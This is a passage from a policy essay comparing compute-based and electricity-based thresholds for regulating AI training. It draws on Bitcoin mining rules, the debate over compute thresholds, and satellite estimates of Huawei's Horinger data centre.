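A fixed energy threshold would instead allow more computation as chips became more efficient. Suppose a government had chosen 98 GWh when the H100 was current because it corresponded to 10²⁶ operations. A developer with Rubin chips could do 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits with the same electricity. With the imaginary chip, it could do about 2.7 × 10²⁷, or 27 times as many as the government had intended.

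An energy threshold would still cover more and more models, but their number would grow more slowly than under a threshold in operations. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If it kept growing at that pace while efficiency improved by a third a year, as it recently has at 8 bits, the electricity used by the largest training runs would triple or nearly quadruple every year.

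Better training methods weaken both kinds of threshold, because developers can make an equally capable model with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If this pace continued, 10²⁵ operations would achieve as much as 2.3 × 10²⁶ did three years earlier, a 23-fold change. The estimate is rough. Its range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which puts the three-year change between 6-fold and nearly 150-fold.

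Better chips would also cause an energy threshold to drift. Chip efficiency doubles every 29 months, which would add a factor of 2.4 over three years, for a total of about 53-fold. A threshold in operations avoids the drift caused by chips, but most of the drift comes from better methods, which affect both kinds of threshold.

### Governments regulated mining by electricity

When governments regulated Bitcoin mining, they focused on its electricity rather than its hash rate. In November 2022, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied mining operations on their own sites. The moratorium didn't apply to miners who bought electricity from the grid. The law set no threshold in megawatts, because its main target was emissions from old plants that miners had brought back into heavy use.

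Texas was more concerned about its grid. A 2023 law requires mining facilities to register with the state's utility regulator if they draw more than 75 megawatts and can switch off a substantial part of that load. Grid operators need to know where these facilities are because a large mine can shut down or start up within minutes. In 2025, Texas introduced connection rules for all new users of at least 75 megawatts, including AI data centres.

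In January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration began an emergency survey of mining companies to find out how much electricity they used. It had previously estimated that mining accounted for between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity use. The mining company Riot and a Texas trade group sued, and within weeks the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had collected. This is one reason estimates of fleet efficiency still depend on voluntary surveys and models.

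A threshold in hashes would have suited none of these purposes. A 75-megawatt site full of Antminer S9s computes about 0.77 exahashes per second (EH/s). With Bitdeer's A4 Ultra Hydro machines, it computes 7.9 EH/s and puts the same load on the grid. If Texas had set its threshold at 0.77 EH/s in 2016, by 2026 the rule would have covered sites drawing as little as 7 megawatts or so. It would also have penalized miners for buying efficient machines, even though the extra hashes do no particular harm.

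AI laws like the EU's are concerned with what a model can do, and electricity use indicates that less directly than FLOP does. A site at Texas's 75-megawatt threshold could do 10²⁶ operations in about 55 days using H100s at 16 bits, or in about 8 days using Rubin chips at 8 bits. The load on the grid is the same in both cases, so the threshold works well as a grid rule, but it would be a poor way to decide which models need safety tests.

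### The argument over compute thresholds

In a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argued for counting operations. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start, so regulators can prepare. In principle, outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model's design. And because training on this scale is expensive, the rules don't affect small companies or most academics. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold as a first step to pick out models for closer examination, then decide what to do based on tests of those models.

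Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between computing and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so the thresholds governments were relying on could soon stop being a useful measure of risk. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion weights, which performed worse than Meta's 2024 Llama 3 model with 8 billion.

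The example is a little weaker than it looks, because the number of training operations depends on tokens as well as weights. Meta trained its small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the rule of six, Llama took 7.2 × 10²³ operations and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴. Llama, the better model, had about 1/22 as many weights but needed about a fifth as many operations. A fivefold reduction in less than a year is still a serious problem for a threshold that stays fixed for several years.

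Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a finished model while barely adding to its training total. They can use better examples, give it access to tools, or let it do more computing before each answer. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, accept much of this. They describe a step in which the Allen Institute for AI trained a 405-billion-weight model on pairs of better and worse answers. The step took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training, and raised the model's average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can improve particular skills by more.

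In reply, they recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. For this purpose, it matters less that a given number of operations produces a better model each year, as long as the most capable models still use the most computing. They therefore want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, even though better methods would be a reason to lower it.

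This defence is reasonable, but once better methods spread, a model outside the top 20 may be as dangerous as last year's best one, and the narrower threshold won't cover it. Erben and colleagues would handle such models with other rules. They also think the approach would fail if companies stopped training larger models and instead improved old ones with methods that need little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, so there is reason to doubt any threshold that lawmakers take years to change.

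*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes the larger change of regulating companies, such as those that spend above a certain amount on AI research, because a dangerous model may come from many experiments and repeated improvements that the total for any one training run doesn't include. The revenue tests in California and New York partly do this, although both states' rules still depend first on the size of a training run.

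### What a power meter can and can't reveal

The great advantage of electricity is that outsiders can measure it. Grid operators meter every large customer, and even a hostile government can't easily hide a data centre's cooling equipment. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings and estimated that these could support 286 megawatts of computers. Moving fans left coloured traces in the images, which helped show which buildings were in use.

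Estimating computing capacity from power took many more assumptions. Cottier and Bye had to estimate when each building opened, which chips Huawei was selling about four months before that, and how fast those chips were. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four. Three of the four buildings were operating, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the computers in use at 170 megawatts, compared with the 286 that the cooling could support.

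Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity, partly because of its size and partly because of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix system does 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second on 559 kW. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, draws 145 kW and is 2.3 times as efficient, which implies a speed of about 180 quadrillion. (The article gives Huawei's speed as 166% higher, but the efficiency figure only makes sense if it is 1.66 times as high.) SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts Nvidia's efficiency slightly higher, at 2.5 times Huawei's.

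If Horinger's 170 megawatts powered Nvidia racks instead, there would be room for about 1,170 of them, equivalent to roughly 211,000 H100s. That is 2.6 times the site's estimated capacity on the same electricity. Now suppose each version of the site spent 30 days on one training run at 16 bits and 40% utilization:

| | Huawei chips | Nvidia GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by the computers | 122 GWh | 122 GWh |
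| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 211,000 |
| Training operations in 30 days | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Above 10²⁶? | no | yes |

An inspector with only the meter readings couldn't distinguish these cases. Even an inspector who knew that the chips came from Huawei couldn't tell whether the site had crossed the threshold, because at the top of Cottier and Bye's range the site would do 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and cross it too.

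The gap could also make an international energy limit unfair. Developers with Huawei's chips would get less than half as much training from the same energy allowance as developers with Nvidia's. This might appeal to American negotiators, but China has plenty of electricity and is short of good chips, so it would have little reason to agree. The gap can also widen over time. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the power draw of Horinger's computers will have grown 2.1-fold, but their 8-bit capacity only 1.7-fold.

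A bigger problem is that most of a data centre's electricity may go to uses other than training a new model. The same chips also answer users' questions, run experiments and generate synthetic data. Mining regulators never had this difficulty, since a Bitcoin ASIC can only mine. A detailed record of power use can offer some clues about whether a data centre is training a model. Meta reported that when thousands of chips paused and resumed together during the training of Llama 3, the site's power changed by tens of megawatts. But reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text, which uses electricity in much the same way as serving customers, and companies can split a training run between sites.

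### Revising the number, or using several

Bitcoin's mining difficulty is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Erben and colleagues describe a similar rule for AI, which would always set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) suggests this would keep the number of models covered manageable. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, whereas a rule tied to the largest run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year.

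The analogy with Bitcoin fails on measurement, because everyone on the Bitcoin network can see when blocks arrive, while the figure for the size of a training run usually comes from the company that did it. As Erben and colleagues point out, a leading lab could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A single huge run would also raise the threshold for everybody, releasing models from safety rules without making them safer. Smaller companies would also struggle to plan, because a competitor's announcement could change their legal duties.

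Regular reviews avoid these problems if someone carries them out and acts on the results. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, backed by a permanent body of experts. If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they would roughly double in size between reviews. The EU and California both have procedures for updating their thresholds, but neither had changed its number by December 2026. California came close to a stronger system in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have had a state body called the Frontier Model Division set the threshold from 2027, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

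SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million. The cost condition keeps the law from covering small developers as computing gets cheaper, but it makes coverage depend on the number format used in training. At $2.75 an hour, 10²⁶ operations on H100s cost about $193 million at 16 bits and $96 million at 8 bits. A developer who used 8 bits would have escaped both rules with the same number of operations and probably a very similar model.

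A revenue test is harder to avoid by changing formats, and accountants already calculate the figure. But revenue is a weak indicator of what a model can do, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful one before it has many customers. California reduces this problem by giving smaller developers lighter duties, rather than none, if their models exceed 10²⁶ operations. The EU can designate a model below its compute threshold on the basis of capabilities, but the AI Office has to learn about the model first.

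Energy use could help check what developers report. If a company says it did 5 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s at 16 bits and 40% utilization, the chips should have used about 25 GWh and the whole site about 49. A site that used only 15 GWh couldn't have done the work as described, because the chips alone would have needed more. A reading of 200 GWh would raise the suspicion that the company did more computation than it reported, but it might truthfully answer that it used the rest to serve customers. An inspector would need records of what the chips were running to check that answer.
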